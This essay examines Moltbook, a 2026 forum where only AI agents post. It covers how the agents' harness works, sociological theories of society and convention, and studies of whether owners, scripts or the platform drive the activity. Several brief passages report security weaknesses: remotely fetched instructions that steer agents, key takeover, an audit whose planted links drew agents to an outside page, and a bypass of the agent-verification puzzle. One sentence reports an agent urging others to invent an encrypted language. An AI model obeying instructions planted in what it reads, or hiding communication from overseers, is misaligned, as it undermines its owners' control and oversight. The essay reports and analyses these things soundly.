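# Can AI Agents in Shared Online Spaces Be Studied as a Social System?

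## What happens when AI agents share an online space?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly reads input, chooses an action and carries it out with tools. It might send an email, run a command or post to a website. Most agents work alone, for one person, but since 2023 researchers and companies have also placed many agents in shared spaces, where the agents read one another's writing. The best known of these spaces is Moltbook, an internet forum that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened on 28 January 2026. Its rules allow only agents to post, comment and vote, though people can read the site.

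Within days of Moltbook's launch, accounts had announced a religion and proclaimed a republic, and some observers had begun to call the site a society. How well that description fits depends a good deal on what triggers an agent to act, what text it receives as input when it writes, and what it keeps afterwards.

### One cycle of an agent on Moltbook

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook for graduate students, define an agent of this kind as a language model plus a harness. The model (the "base model" from here on) is the trained network that takes in text and generates more text. The harness is ordinary computer code that assembles the model's input, runs the commands in its output and feeds back the results. On Moltbook the usual harness is OpenClaw, a free personal assistant by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. People run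 it on their own machines and connect it to a base model of their choice, such as Anthropic's Claude, one of OpenAI's GPT models or DeepSeek. Many agents therefore share the same base model, and what distinguishes them is mostly the text that their owners and their own past activity have added.

To join, an owner sends the agent a link to a "skill", a file of plain-language instructions and ready-made commands. The programmer Simon Willison went through this file two days after the launch and found commands for registering an account, reading posts, adding posts and comments, and opening new topic forums, or "submolts" (Willison, 2026, *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*). The owner confirms ownership with a public tweet. The skill also includes an instruction for the agent to add Moltbook to the checklist it consults whenever its timer goes off.

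That timer is the heartbeat, and each cycle starts with it. The OpenClaw documentation of April 2026 gives a default interval of 30 minutes, or an hour with some kinds of Anthropic login, and owners can change it or switch it off. When the heartbeat fires, the harness sends the model a standard prompt: read the checklist, follow it strictly, and return a short acknowledgement if nothing needs attention. The Moltbook entry applies only if four hours or more have passed since the last visit. With default settings, then, roughly one heartbeat in eight leads to a visit. (Schlicht told reporters that agents look in every 30 minutes or so, which fits the timer better than it fits this rule.)

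When a visit is due, the agent fetches another page of instructions from Moltbook's server and follows it. Willison worried that this was a security hole, since whoever controls that page controls what the agents do next. It also complicates research, because if thousands of agents change their behaviour on the same afternoon, the cause may be an edit to the page.

The model's input also includes the agent's own files. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists operating instructions, a description of the owner, the agent's name and "vibe", long-term memory, and a persona file called SOUL.md. Owners can write the persona file or keep the default text. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It instructs the agent to have opinions and encourages it to revise the file over time, provided the agent tells the user. A new agent that writes publicly about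 who it is becoming may therefore be doing little more than paraphrasing its instructions.

An agent's ordinary use also shapes its persona. The blogger Scott Alexander followed the site through its first days and wrote two long posts about it. One of them, Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, describes a prolific agent whose owner uses it for reminders of Islamic prayer times. On the forum, the agent writes in the character of a Muslim jurist.

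Next the agent requests a feed through the site's programming interface (API), which lets programs exchange structured data with the server. The server returns a list of posts, such as the newest or the highest-rated, and the agent sees nothing else of Moltbook unless it requests more. Persona, memory and feed are now together in one long input. The base model generates a continuation, which may be a comment, a new post, a vote or nothing. The harness sends the result back through the API with the agent's secret key, and the site publishes it. The key was the weak point in the early weeks, because a person who held it could post as the agent. Gal Nagli of the security firm Wiz told Fortune (2026) that nobody could verify whether a person or an agent had written a given post.

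Posts can get quick replies even if no agent watches the site continuously. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, collected the posts and comments of the first 12 days and found a median wait of 34.2 seconds before a post received its first comment. The dataset has 16,419 commenting accounts, and if each visited once every four hours, some agent would arrive about once a second. The posting rates fit the official schedule less well, since 14,122 of the 34,905 authors had rates above ten an hour. Some of that may be short bursts within one visit, but it seems likely that many owners ran their agents on other schedules or drove the accounts with simple scripts.

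### What an agent keeps

Nothing that happens on Moltbook changes the base model's weights, the billions of numbers that were set in training before the agent first ran. Two agents running on the same model still have the same weights after months of posting in different parts of the site.

According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the model "only remembers what gets saved to disk; there is no hidden state." The agent writes daily notes, and a background process selects items from them for a long-term memory file, which the harness loads at the start of later sessions. All of this is plain text that the agent can read and edit, as Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains. An owner can therefore open the folder and see exactly what the agent will remember, but a researcher who only reads Moltbook can't.

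"No hidden state" needs a qualification, because a heartbeat runs by default inside the agent's main session, which includes the conversation so far. OpenClaw estimates that history at around 100,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for a heartbeat in a fresh session. An agent may therefore still have the morning's feed in its input that afternoon, even if it saved nothing, but it loses any unsaved posts when the session resets.

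Agents can influence one another in a lasting way only through a saved file, leftover session history, or the forum itself, where old posts stay up for agents to read again. The default heartbeat prompt does not tell the agent to save anything. More recent versions of OpenClaw also prevent material from untrusted sources from being saved automatically to long-term memory, and a stranger's post would presumably count as untrusted.

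Moltbook posts could slowly affect model weights in one way. The site is public, and companies may train future models on it. Brach and colleagues tested this on a small scale by further training an existing model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on Moltbook posts. Its score on a truthfulness test fell from 0.366 to 0.187. But training on a Reddit sample of the same size produced a comparable drop, so the experiment gives little reason to think that agents' writing is especially harmful as training data.

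### From launch to Meta

Schlicht has said that he wrote none of Moltbook's code and directed an AI assistant to build it. The site grew fast. On 30 January its front page, which Willison reproduced, showed 32,912 agents, 2,364 submolts, 3,130 posts and 22,046 comments, or about ten registered agents for every post. Brach and colleagues' crawl, which ends on 7 February, holds 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments, with two thirds of the posts in one catch-all submolt, "general". By 7 February the site claimed about 1.5 million agents, which belonged to some 17,000 human owners.

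A few kinds of post made the site famous. Some were about Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion (the lobster is OpenClaw's running joke). In Brach and colleagues' topic analysis, these posts form a cluster around the words "sacred", "church" and "covenant". Others were manifestos. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* reproduces part of one from "The Claw Republic", a submolt that an agent running on Claude set up as the "first government & society of molts". In another widely shared post, an agent urged others to create an encrypted language of their own.

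Most of the traffic was duller. Cryptocurrency tokens, self-introductions, memory files and upvotes were among the prominent topics in the crawl. Some of it was useful. Willison picked out an agent's account of how it had come to operate its owner's Android phone remotely, with a link to a setup guide. Alexander warned that a human might have initiated any particularly interesting post, but he thought the comments came too quickly and were too numerous for people to have typed them all.

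On 31 January journalists reported that an open database let anyone take control of any agent on Moltbook, and the site went offline while its operators fixed the flaw and reset every key. In February they added a test for users to prove they were AI agents, not humans. It was a lobster-themed arithmetic puzzle in garbled text that a language model can read faster than a person. Critics pointed out that a person could use a script to send the puzzle to a model.

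Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026 for an undisclosed sum and moved its team into Meta Superintelligence Labs. On 6 June the site claimed 2,895,874 registered agents, of which 206,839 were "human-verified". Neither figure measures how many agents still post. The forum was apparently still running in the autumn, since *Quand les réseaux sociaux n’ont même plus besoin de nous* (Charles and Gherman, 2026), an article published on 6 November, discusses it in the present tense.

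### Earlier populations

Moltbook's predecessors differ from it mainly in who controlled them. In Generative Agents (2023), Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford and Google built a small simulated town, put 25 agents in it, and wrote each agent's opening biography. Each agent kept a log of its experiences in plain language and occasionally condensed it into broader reflections. The software retrieved the log entries that seemed recent, important and relevant. OpenClaw's developers cite this work as a source for their memory design.

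Project Sid (2024), by the start-up Altera, ran up to about 1,000 agents in the video game Minecraft. The game supplied the physics and the researchers supplied much of the rest, including, in some runs, a tax law that the agents could obey or amend. These agents also had memory. Chirper.ai, a social network for agents that opened in 2023, is closer to Moltbook in form, and researchers have studied about 65,000 of its accounts. Members of the public wrote a short description of each character, but the company's software ran the agents, so the company decided what each agent remembered from one post to the next.

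In all three cases, one organisation operated every agent. On Moltbook, thousands of owners operate the agents, each with their own files, schedule and choice of model. Nobody outside can stop the forum, rerun it from the start or read all the prompts. Researchers can study a population that no laboratory assembled, but without most of the control that made the earlier populations easy to interpret.

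### Simulating people and studying agents

Researchers use agent populations for two different purposes, which are easy to confuse because the software looks the same. Some want stand-ins for people. They might test a new forum rule on agents before imposing it on human users, which works only if the agents do roughly what people would have done. Generative Agents, which asked human judges how believable its characters were, belongs mostly to this tradition. Other researchers want to know what agents themselves do when they meet, since agents now meet outside simulations.

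Brach and colleagues ran an emotion classifier over posts on Moltbook and found anger as the leading emotion in only 63 of them, about 0.03%. They suggest that this is because commercial models are trained to avoid hostile language. The lack of anger is a serious defect if the site is used as a model of a human forum, but it is a useful result for studying agents. Similarly, whether agents form a society is a separate question from whether they resemble people. They could depend on one another in ways that produce lasting patterns without resembling people, or write posts much like people's without any such dependence.

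### The dispute

Elon Musk said the site's launch marked the "very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI might surpass human intelligence, as Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, called the activity there "takeoff-adjacent", referring to the runaway growth of machine ability in science fiction. A few days later he called the site a dumpster fire and told people not to run the software on their computers.

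The technology writer Azeem Azhar made a more specific case for emergence, meaning order that arises across a population from local interactions without central direction. In a passage that the German broadcaster DW quotes, he wrote that communities form and moderation norms take shape on Moltbook, and that "None of this was scripted." He is partly right, since no one is known to have planned the site's communities. But the skill file supplied the command for opening one, and a copy in Open Skill Index's *Awesome-omni-skill moltbook* includes an appeal for agents to take part because "Communities need participation to thrive."

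Willison said the agents "just play out science fiction scenarios they have seen in their ...". He called the content slop, but took the site as evidence that agents had become significantly more powerful over the preceding months. He and Azhar disagree about where the patterns come from. If Willison is right, a single agent told to post on a new forum for AIs should write much the same scripture and manifestos without reading other agents' posts, whereas on Azhar's account those posts should change what it writes.

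Alexander ran something close to this test when he asked his own agent to take part. He judged that its comments fell within the same range as the others. But his agent was presumably reading the forum as it wrote, so either explanation would predict what he saw.

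## What would make a population of agents a social system?

Azhar and Willison could agree on every fact about Moltbook and still disagree about whether communities form there, because "community" and "society" have no settled definition for agents. As a working definition, a social system is a population whose members' behaviour depends on one another's in ways that produce lasting patterns. This deliberately broad definition does not require members to have minds, and it includes some populations that few people would call societies. Sociologists and philosophers have proposed stricter criteria, and whether a population of agents qualifies depends on which of them is applied.

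### Meaning directed at others

Max Weber's *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* sets a demanding standard. Behaviour counts as "action" only if the person attaches a subjective meaning to it. Action is social if that meaning takes account of other people's behaviour, and this guides what the person does. When everyone in the street opens an umbrella because it has started to rain, that is ordinarily not social action, since each person is reacting to the rain. A collision between two cyclists is an event much like a branch falling, but their attempts to avoid each other are social action, and so is the argument afterwards. The other people can be strangers, as when someone accepts money because he expects people he has never met to accept it from him later.

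Imitation is harder to classify. Someone who copies a neighbour's technique because it is useful isn't acting socially in Weber's sense, even though the neighbour's behaviour caused the change, but someone who copies it because it is fashionable is. An agent that adopts a style of post because its feed was full of it looks more like the first person, though Weber admits that observers often can't distinguish mere influence from meaningful orientation to others.

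He defines a social relationship as the behaviour of several people who each take account of the others, and he says it exists only as a probability that such behaviour will occur. A state ceases to exist, sociologically, when people are no longer likely to take it into account when they act. The parties can understand the relationship differently, or be wrong about each other. This part of the theory applies fairly easily to agents. Whether the Claw Republic exists would depend on how likely agents are to take it into account when they act after reading its manifesto.

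The rest of Weber's account is hard to apply to agents. He restricts action to human individuals and thinks a machine is intelligible only through the meaning that its production and use have for people. On that view, any social action on Moltbook is the owners' action. He does allow that a sociology of people's relations with animals is possible in theory, so far as people can understand animals, but he says there is no reliable way to find out an animal's state of mind. This problem is worse with agents, because they write fluent accounts of their own states of mind after training on enormous numbers of human ones.

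### Systems made of communications

Niklas Luhmann, a later German sociologist, left people out of his definition. *Unlocking Luhmann*, a glossary of his theory co-written by the sociologist Elena Esposito, describes a social system as a network of communications, each of which arises from earlier ones and leads to more. People's thoughts belong to the system's environment. A communication combines three selections: information (it is raining), utterance (somebody chose to mention it) and understanding, in which a receiver distinguishes the information from the choice to utter it. Communication occurs even if the receiver misunderstands. A rumbling stomach conveys information, but it isn't communicating, because nobody treats the rumble as a chosen utterance.

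Luhmann's theory seems to fit a forum of agents. If one agent promotes a cryptocurrency token and another replies that the first is only saying so because its owner holds the token, the reply distinguishes what was said from why it was said, at least on the surface of the text. But in Luhmann's theory, although communications do not consist of thoughts, a social system could no longer reproduce itself if conscious minds stopped taking part.

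Esposito (2017), in *Artificial Communication*, examined how far algorithms strain that condition. She starts from the receiver, so communication can occur without the source intending it. If a man waves away a fly and a passer-by takes it for a greeting, communication has occurred. Normally, though, each party chooses what to do based on what the other might choose, and both know this. Sociologists call this double contingency. A robotic toy offers a child only a reflection of it, because the toy returns the child's own responses from a new angle.

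According to Esposito, learning algorithms go further. Google's original ranking method used the links people had made between pages rather than the pages' content, so a searcher received an answer built from the choices of many other people. She calls this "virtual double contingency" and leaves open whether to call it communication.

In her cases a thinking person receives the message, but on Moltbook the receiver is usually another agent. Anyone applying Luhmann's theory there has two options. They can treat the human spectators as the receivers, but then posts that no person reads are not communications. Or they can drop the requirement that anybody think, but then it is unclear how to exclude two servers exchanging status messages.

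### Studying conduct without settling the question of minds

A third approach is to study how agents behave without first deciding whether they form a society. In 2019 the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan and colleagues proposed a science of "machine behaviour", which would study machines as a class of actors with their own patterns of conduct. An essay in Nautilus compares the field to the study of animal behaviour, in which researchers can observe animals and run experiments without necessarily examining their physiology. This approach justifies much of the research on Moltbook, including counts of replies and experiments that alter an agent's feed. It was not meant to define the threshold at which a group of machines becomes a society, and it does not provide one.

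In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, Cha and Kim (2026) looked for collective identity in 1,706 Moltbook posts, defining it purely as a public claim. To count as a strong claim, a post had to refer to AI agents as a category and include at least two of the following: a shared circumstance, a contrast with other groups such as AI companies, or a view of what agents are owed or threatened by. They ignored experience for a practical reason, arguing that agents would be uninterpretable if identity required it.

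The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" brings some mental vocabulary back in. Taking this stance towards a system means treating it as rational, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. People do this with chess programs because "it wants to protect its queen" predicts moves better than any description of the circuits that a player could use. The alternatives are to predict from the laws of physics (the physical stance) or from what the system was built to do (the design stance). Dennett holds that a system has beliefs, in the only sense that matters, if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail.

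Each claim that an agent believes or wants something should add to what the design stance already explains. The design stance explains why an agent visits Moltbook every four hours, so "it misses its friends" adds nothing. "It wants upvotes" might add something if the agent drops topics that score badly and takes up ones that score well. Even then, the intentional stance applies to single agents, and a population of believers in Dennett's sense could ignore one another completely.

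### Regularities, conventions and norms

Reports from Moltbook often describe a common behaviour as a norm, which is a much stronger claim than it looks. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of convention in 1969. Take a population P and a situation S that keeps recurring among its members. A regularity R in their behaviour is a convention if, in almost every instance of S:

- almost everyone conforms to R;
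- almost everyone expects almost everyone else to conform to R;
- almost everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- almost everyone prefers that any one more person conform to R, on condition that almost everyone else does;
- almost everyone would prefer that any one more person conform to some alternative R′, incompatible with R, on condition that almost everyone else conformed to R′.

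All of this must also be common knowledge in P, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The usual example is driving in Britain, where drivers keep left because the others do, and would keep right if the others did.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) reserves "social norm" for rules that people have some temptation to break, such as splitting money fairly. In her account, a rule is a social norm if enough members of the population know of it and prefer to follow it provided they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it, perhaps with sanctions if they don't (a normative expectation). Weber's "convention" is closer to Bicchieri's social norm than to Lewis's convention, because Weber means a custom that the group enforces through disapproval.

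Only the first of Lewis's conditions is about how common a behavior is. The others concern what members expect, and what they would do if others behaved differently. On Bicchieri's account, a norm can exist even when hardly anyone follows it, because people are willing to comply only if others do and have concluded that others don't. Counting posts therefore can't show whether a norm exists.

Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found the phrase "my human" throughout Moltbook's first posts. Agents may write it because they expect other agents to, or because it seems a natural thing for an AI to write on a forum for AIs, in which case they would write it on an empty forum too. One could test this by showing some agents a feed in which everyone writes "my owner" and seeing whether they switch, but those that switched might only be copying. For a norm in Bicchieri's sense,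 one would also want to see agents react to evidence of disapproval while the phrase stays equally frequent. Lewis's common knowledge is even harder to establish on Moltbook, because each agent sees only the part of the forum it has requested.

### A ladder of claims

These distinctions suggest an order in which to make claims about a population of agents, from cheap to expensive.

1. **Agents are present together.** They have access to one another's output. A list of registered accounts is weak evidence even of this, because many may never read anything.
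2. **They respond to one another.** What an agent writes depends on what another agent wrote, so a different post would have drawn a different reply. Holtz looks for signs of this in returned replies and sustained threads. A comment that would fit under any post doesn't count for much.
3. **They change one another.** After an exchange, an agent behaves differently on later occasions, when the other agent's text is no longer newly in front of it. An OpenClaw agent can do this only if it has kept some record of the exchange or rereads it. The researcher also has to exclude a new instruction from the owner, an edit to the platform's instructions and an update to the base model.
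4. **Patterns outlast their members.** The original agents leave and newcomers carry on the practice. Here the rival explanation is that the newcomers run on the same base model and would have started the practice anyway.
5. **Members follow shared expectations.** Agents conform because they expect others to conform, and would behave differently if those expectations changed.

A population meets the working definition of a social system at the fourth step, provided that interaction produced the lasting pattern. Lewis and Bicchieri require the fifth step. Weber's valid order requires at least the fifth step, because members must also regard its rules as binding or as a model to follow. Luhmann requires little more than the second, as long as the responses continue and somebody understands them. The steps are ordered by evidence rather than strict logic, as one of the cases below shows.

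### Four populations on the ladder

Two people go on holiday and switch on automatic email replies. A message from one account triggers a reply from the other, which triggers another, and by morning there are thousands. Each message depends causally on the one before, so the pair reaches the second step, but only barely, because the replies ignore the content. Many such programs prevent these loops by keeping a list of addresses they have already answered, so an incoming message changes how the program treats the next one from the same address. If this counts as the third step, the step is too easy to reach, and it seems better to require that the change depend on what the other party wrote. Weber would not count any of this as social action, just as he did not count an accidental collision between two cyclists.

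Trading algorithms in a financial market meet the working definition even though they have no minds. Each reacts to prices that the others' orders have moved, and rivals' behaviour has a lasting effect on those that re-estimate their settings from recent data. Patterns of price and volume can persist even after every program that contributed to them has been replaced. But Weber described markets as uniformities that arise because dealers pursue their own interests and take into account how they expect others to behave. He would find the social action among the firms that wrote the programs, since they think about their competitors. The owners of agents on Moltbook are in a similar position, except that many of them may pay little attention to what their agents post.

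Ants, unlike AI agents, have no owners. They lay chemical trails to food, other ants follow and reinforce the trails, and the colony keeps working after individual workers die. Weber accepts that researchers can identify "workers" and "soldiers" by how they help keep an insect colony alive, but he doubts that anyone will show much about what the insects mean by their behavior. An ant colony therefore reaches the fourth step but fails his test. It also shows how inheritance and interaction can together produce a pattern, since ants inherit the tendency to follow trails but establish the route to this week's food source by interacting. The shared base model is a rough counterpart of that inheritance.

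Suppose a thousand copies of one model, each running separately, were asked the same question and 940 gave the same answer. The copies never interacted, so this isn't a consensus, though an observer who saw only the answers might mistake it for a strong one. As with the people in Weber's example who all open their umbrellas when it rains, the copies respond to the same thing and not to one another, so the population doesn't reach the first step.

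The case is harder if each copy is asked to name the city it thinks the other copies will name. The copies may well choose the same city, and each answer would then depend on an expectation about the others. This looks like part of the fifth step without the second, third or fourth. The expectation comes from the copies' shared training, and no copy has learned anything from another. Agents on Moltbook could likewise arrive with matching expectations about how a forum works. To show that the forum produced an expectation, a researcher has to show that the agents didn't already have it when they arrived.

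### "No minds, therefore no society"

Many people who hear of Moltbook object at once that language models have no minds, so talk of an agent society is a category mistake. Spelled out with Weber's help, the argument runs like this:

1. A society consists of social relationships among its members.
2. In a social relationship, members orient their conduct to one another by attaching meaning to it.
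3. Only something with a mind can attach meaning to its conduct.
4. Agents built on language models have no minds.
5. So a population of such agents is not a society.

The conclusion follows, but each premise has opponents. Luhmann rejects the first because his systems consist of communications, although he also requires minds to take part, so much of the argument still applies. Weber's own account weakens the second. He thinks that people act mostly from habit or while only half-conscious of what they mean, and that sociologists reason as if people were clearly aware of it. If sociologists can reason this way about most human action, a critic needs to explain why they can't do the same for agents. Weber would probably answer that people are at least sometimes aware of what they mean, and that sociologists know this because they are people themselves.

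Functionalists dispute the third and fourth premises together. They hold that something is a belief or an expectation because of what causes it and what it does, whatever it is made of. Suppose an agent reads fifty threads in a submolt, writes in its memory file that posts without working code get no replies there, and from then on includes code. The note came from evidence about how others behave, and it now guides how the agent behaves towards them. Functionalists would count that as an expectation, or enough of one to support a social relationship, and they see no need to settle questions about inner experience first.

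I think most of the force of "no minds" is gone if functionalism is right, but the reply has gaps.

It doesn't settle how much of the role a state has to fill to count as an expectation. The auto-responder's address list also arises from others' behaviour and guides later conduct, but calling it an expectation would make the word mean very little. Dennett would grade such cases by how much describing a system in mental terms helps us predict what it does, which is reasonable but doesn't identify the point at which a society begins.

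Obligation is another difficulty. Weber contrasts furniture movers, who advertise when leases expire because it pays, with a civil servant who arrives at the office on time partly because staying away would offend his sense of duty. An agent could behave somewhat like the civil servant by following a rule even when no other agent can see whether it does, and by objecting when others break it. But an instruction in its persona file to be considerate might produce the same behavior, and functionalism alone doesn't determine whether the agent is then bound by a rule of the group or is carrying out its owner's wishes.

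Even if all four premises are true, the argument shows only that agents have no society in Weber's sense, which is less than its supporters tend to assume. Agents may still change one another's behaviour and sustain practices that outlast any single account. Weber himself says that purely reactive imitation may matter to sociology as much as social action does.

A functionalist needs evidence about causes inside the agent, but a forum shows only posts. Cha and Kim faced this problem with the identity claims they studied, which came from just 26 of the 227 authors in their main analysis. They compare these authors to the activists who give a human movement its way of describing events, but concede that a few busy accounts whose prompts or training favour such language would have produced the same data.

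## Who produces the activity: agents, owners or the platform?

The doubt about what produced Cha and Kim's identity claims applies to almost everything on Moltbook. An agent may have written a new verse of lobster scripture on a scheduled visit, or because its owner told it to write something religious. A person with the agent's key may have written and posted the verse without using a language model, or a script may be posting verses through dozens of accounts. The platform may have contributed too, since its instructions suggest topics and its ranking affects what an agent reads before it writes.

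Attributing a post means deciding whether the agent, its owner or the platform produced it, or how much each contributed, since several can shape the same post. The Network Contagion Research Institute examined about 47,000 posts from Moltbook's first three days and judged attribution "fundamentally ambiguous". Some researchers have limited their claims because of this ambiguity. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) presents its findings as patterns on the site, not as clean evidence about independent agents. Cha and Kim did not check that the accounts in their data, the busiest of which posted 6,384 times in 15 days, were non-human. But Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, argues that the problem can be solved and proposes a test based on the timing of posts.

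### Owners and their accounts

Wiz examined Moltbook's open database and found about 17,000 owners for 1.5 million registered agents, or about 88 agents per owner. Most of the registered agents were silent. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, collected the site's posts on 2 February, when it displayed about 1.6 million agents, and found that only 20,894 had ever posted, not many more than the number of owners.

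*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) studied a later and larger sample, with 1.3 million posts up to 9 March. Its agent profiles link to 106,916 different accounts on X (formerly Twitter), only eight of which have more than one agent. One person can hold many X accounts, so these figures don't support the paper's conclusion that Moltbook has no bot farms. About 71% of the linked accounts had a default picture and no biography. The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents* reports that researchers at the security firm Zenity Labs ran several Moltbook accounts during an audit and found the limit of one agent per person trivial to get round. The 88-to-1 ratio describes sign-ups, and nobody has a reliable count of the people behind the accounts that post.

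Some people took part without an agent. A Wired reporter infiltrated the site by posing as an agent, and Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. These cases show that people sometimes passed as agents, but not how often.

### Scripts

Li documents the clearest case of bot farming, in which someone uses a group of automated accounts to flood a site. Four accounts wrote 131,399 (32.4%) of the 405,707 comments that Li had collected by 5 February. Nearly all of their comments with a readable date came on that day. At least two of the four accounts commented on each of 877 posts, typically 12 seconds apart. The four accounts' share of comments then fell to 0.5%.

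Li attributes the four accounts to a single controller, but found that their comments varied more than those of ordinary accounts, and concedes that several operators or deliberately varied prompts may explain this. The 32.4% figure may also be too high for the site as a whole, because Brach and colleagues' crawl, which ends two days later, contains more than five times as many comments as Li's data.

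Scripts probably account for a large share of the posts too. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 64.1% of posts in the catch-all submolt "general" were automated operations for minting cryptocurrency tokens. These posts make up about two in five of all posts in their data, so counting them as agents talking would distort the picture of agent conversation.

### The platform's instructions and ranking

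Zerhoudi and colleagues also looked for the platform's influence. They used the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, to recover 41 versions of the files that Moltbook supplies to agents. They found six changes to the instructions, and for most of these they compared activity in the week before with activity in the week after.

Activity sometimes changed sharply after a change in rules or instructions. After a rule of 14 February against cryptocurrency promotion in "general", such posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day. Around 1 March the platform rewrote its heartbeat page, adding an instruction not to post merely because some time had passed, and daily posts on the site fell by 48%. The new page also included a direct request that agents upvote whatever they enjoyed, but the share of comments with upvotes rose only slightly, from 4.4% to 4.8%.

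The researchers conclude from these cases that hard constraints work and that soft guidance works only when it appears as a step in the agent's checklist. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The instruction not to post needlessly is very soft guidance, yet they credit it with halving the volume. On 8 February the platform limited new agents to 3 posts and 20 comments in their first day, and first-day activity then fell from 32.91 actions per agent to 3.96. Almost all of the fall was in comments, which dropped from about 29 per agent to fewer than one. A limit of 20 can't cause a drop that large by itself. The comment flood of early February had just ended, which may explain much of it. Agents also averaged 3.57 first-day posts after the change, above the supposed limit of 3.

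The platform still matters. Every example posting command in the 41 versions names "general" as the destination, which helps explain why so many posts ended up there. Li used a keyword search to find posts that matched topics suggested in the skill file, such as "share something you helped your human with today". Only 2.46% matched, but they averaged 38.16 upvotes, compared with 7.74 for the rest. The share is probably an underestimate, because the search would miss posts that took up a suggestion in other words.

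The platform's ranking of posts also affects what agents do. According to The Decoder's account of Zenity's audit, a fault kept some posts at the top of the "hot" feed for more than 17 days, although the feed was supposed to rotate. Agents kept seeing and commenting on the same posts, some of which passed 113,000 comments. Votes cancelled out because each new vote removed an earlier one. An observer unaware of these faults might have inferred that agents were fascinated by a few topics and reluctant to vote.

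Zenity also tested whether agents were reading the forum by publishing posts that linked to a harmless page of its own. Within a week, more than 1,000 distinct agent endpoints in over 70 countries had visited the page. This is good evidence that a real population of agents was reading the forum and acting on what it found. It also means that outsiders with no agent of their own could trigger some of the activity that researchers were measuring. Zenity described the population as a "relatively small, globally distributed network", probably amplified by automation and by people running several accounts.

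### A test based on timing

Li's test relies on the heartbeat, the timer that wakes an agent. An agent woken this way should post at fairly even intervals, whereas its owner will prompt it at irregular times. To measure evenness, Li takes the gaps between an account's successive posts and divides their standard deviation by their mean. This ratio, the coefficient of variation, is 0 when all the gaps are equal and rises as they become more uneven. Li leaves out comments because an agent can respond immediately when another account mentions it.

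The data cover the site's first fourteen days. Of 55,932 accounts, 9,838 had posted at least five times, the minimum Li required for a score. Li classifies 15.3% of these accounts as autonomous (scores below 0.5), 54.8% as human-influenced (scores above 1.0) and the remaining 29.9% as mixed.

In *Autoreflection*, the philosopher Holly Lewis (2026) accepts that an account that posts exactly on the hour or half-hour, day and night, for a week almost certainly isn't a person. But Lewis considers irregular posting weak evidence of human control, because agents can post irregularly for many other reasons. The owner's laptop may be shut, or the owner may have run out of paid model use. The site may have blocked the agent for posting too often, or the agent may have run on schedule and posted nothing.

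The effect of that last possibility is easy to calculate. Suppose an agent wakes every *T* hours and posts with probability *p* each time, regardless of what it did before. The number of wake-ups from one post to the next then has a mean of 1/*p* and a standard deviation of √(1−*p*)/*p*. Multiplying both by *T* converts them to hours, but *T* cancels when the standard deviation is divided by the mean, so the coefficient of variation is √(1−*p*). An agent that posts on half its wake-ups has a coefficient of 0.71 and is classified as mixed, even though no person has intervened. It would have to post on more than three-quarters of its wake-ups to be classified as autonomous.

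The outage distorts the coefficient more. Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours at the start of February, by Li's count. An agent with nine gaps of 4 hours and one of 44 has a mean gap of 8 hours and a standard deviation of 12, so its coefficient is 1.5 and it counts as human-influenced. Li's methods section mentions removing only gaps shorter than a second, so the outage gap appears to have stayed in the calculation. More data wouldn't have helped much. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for the full fourteen days, apart from the outage, would have 73 gaps of 4 hours and one of 44, and would still score 1.02.

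A change in the platform's instructions has a similar effect. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that on 5 February, in the middle of Li's fourteen days, Moltbook changed its instructions to agents from visiting every four hours to visiting every 30 minutes. An agent that followed the instructions exactly and posted on each visit might have ten gaps of four hours followed by ninety of half an hour, which would give it a score of 1.24.

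Li's figures fit this explanation. In two separate windows of a few days each after the restart, 47.9% and then 39.3% of accounts scored as autonomous, far above the 15.3% for the whole period. Li thinks that longer windows reveal irregularity that shorter ones miss. That must be partly right, but the platform caused some of the irregularity. The window from 30 January to 2 February, with only 9.2% autonomous, needs another explanation. Perhaps many owners really were playing with their new agents that weekend.

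The test can also err in the opposite direction. OpenClaw has a second kind of timer, the cron job, which runs tasks on a precise schedule (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026). An owner could use one to publish an advertisement at nine every morning, and the account would score close to 0. Li concedes that owners may have agents post promotional material at regular intervals.

Software can also be extremely irregular. Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated coefficients for the 100 most active accounts still running in March, counting posts and comments together, and 99 were irregular. Most acted in rapid bursts separated by long pauses. The busiest account had a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions, which is too fast for a person to be typing.

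### Do other signals agree?

If irregular timing reflects human control, it should accompany other signs of human control. In the 7 February version of the paper, Li reports that it does. The share of accounts belonging to X accounts with no followers, which might be disposable, rose from 18.3% among the most regular accounts to 28.5% among the most irregular. A score for promotional and similar content rose from 0.057 to 0.118. Both relationships were weak, but Li presented the agreement between independent signals as validation of the method.

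The agreement disappeared in the version of 12 February, posted five days later. This version includes more posts, requires at least five per account instead of three, and no longer uses comments in the timing score. Li finds no significant association between timing and content (P = 0.20) or between timing and the type of owner account (P = 0.42), and now argues that the signals measure different aspects of human influence and that their independence is informative. That could be true, but if agreement would have supported the method and disagreement doesn't count against it, the comparison was a weak test. One sentence in the later version's discussion of limitations still cites "convergence with temporal signals".

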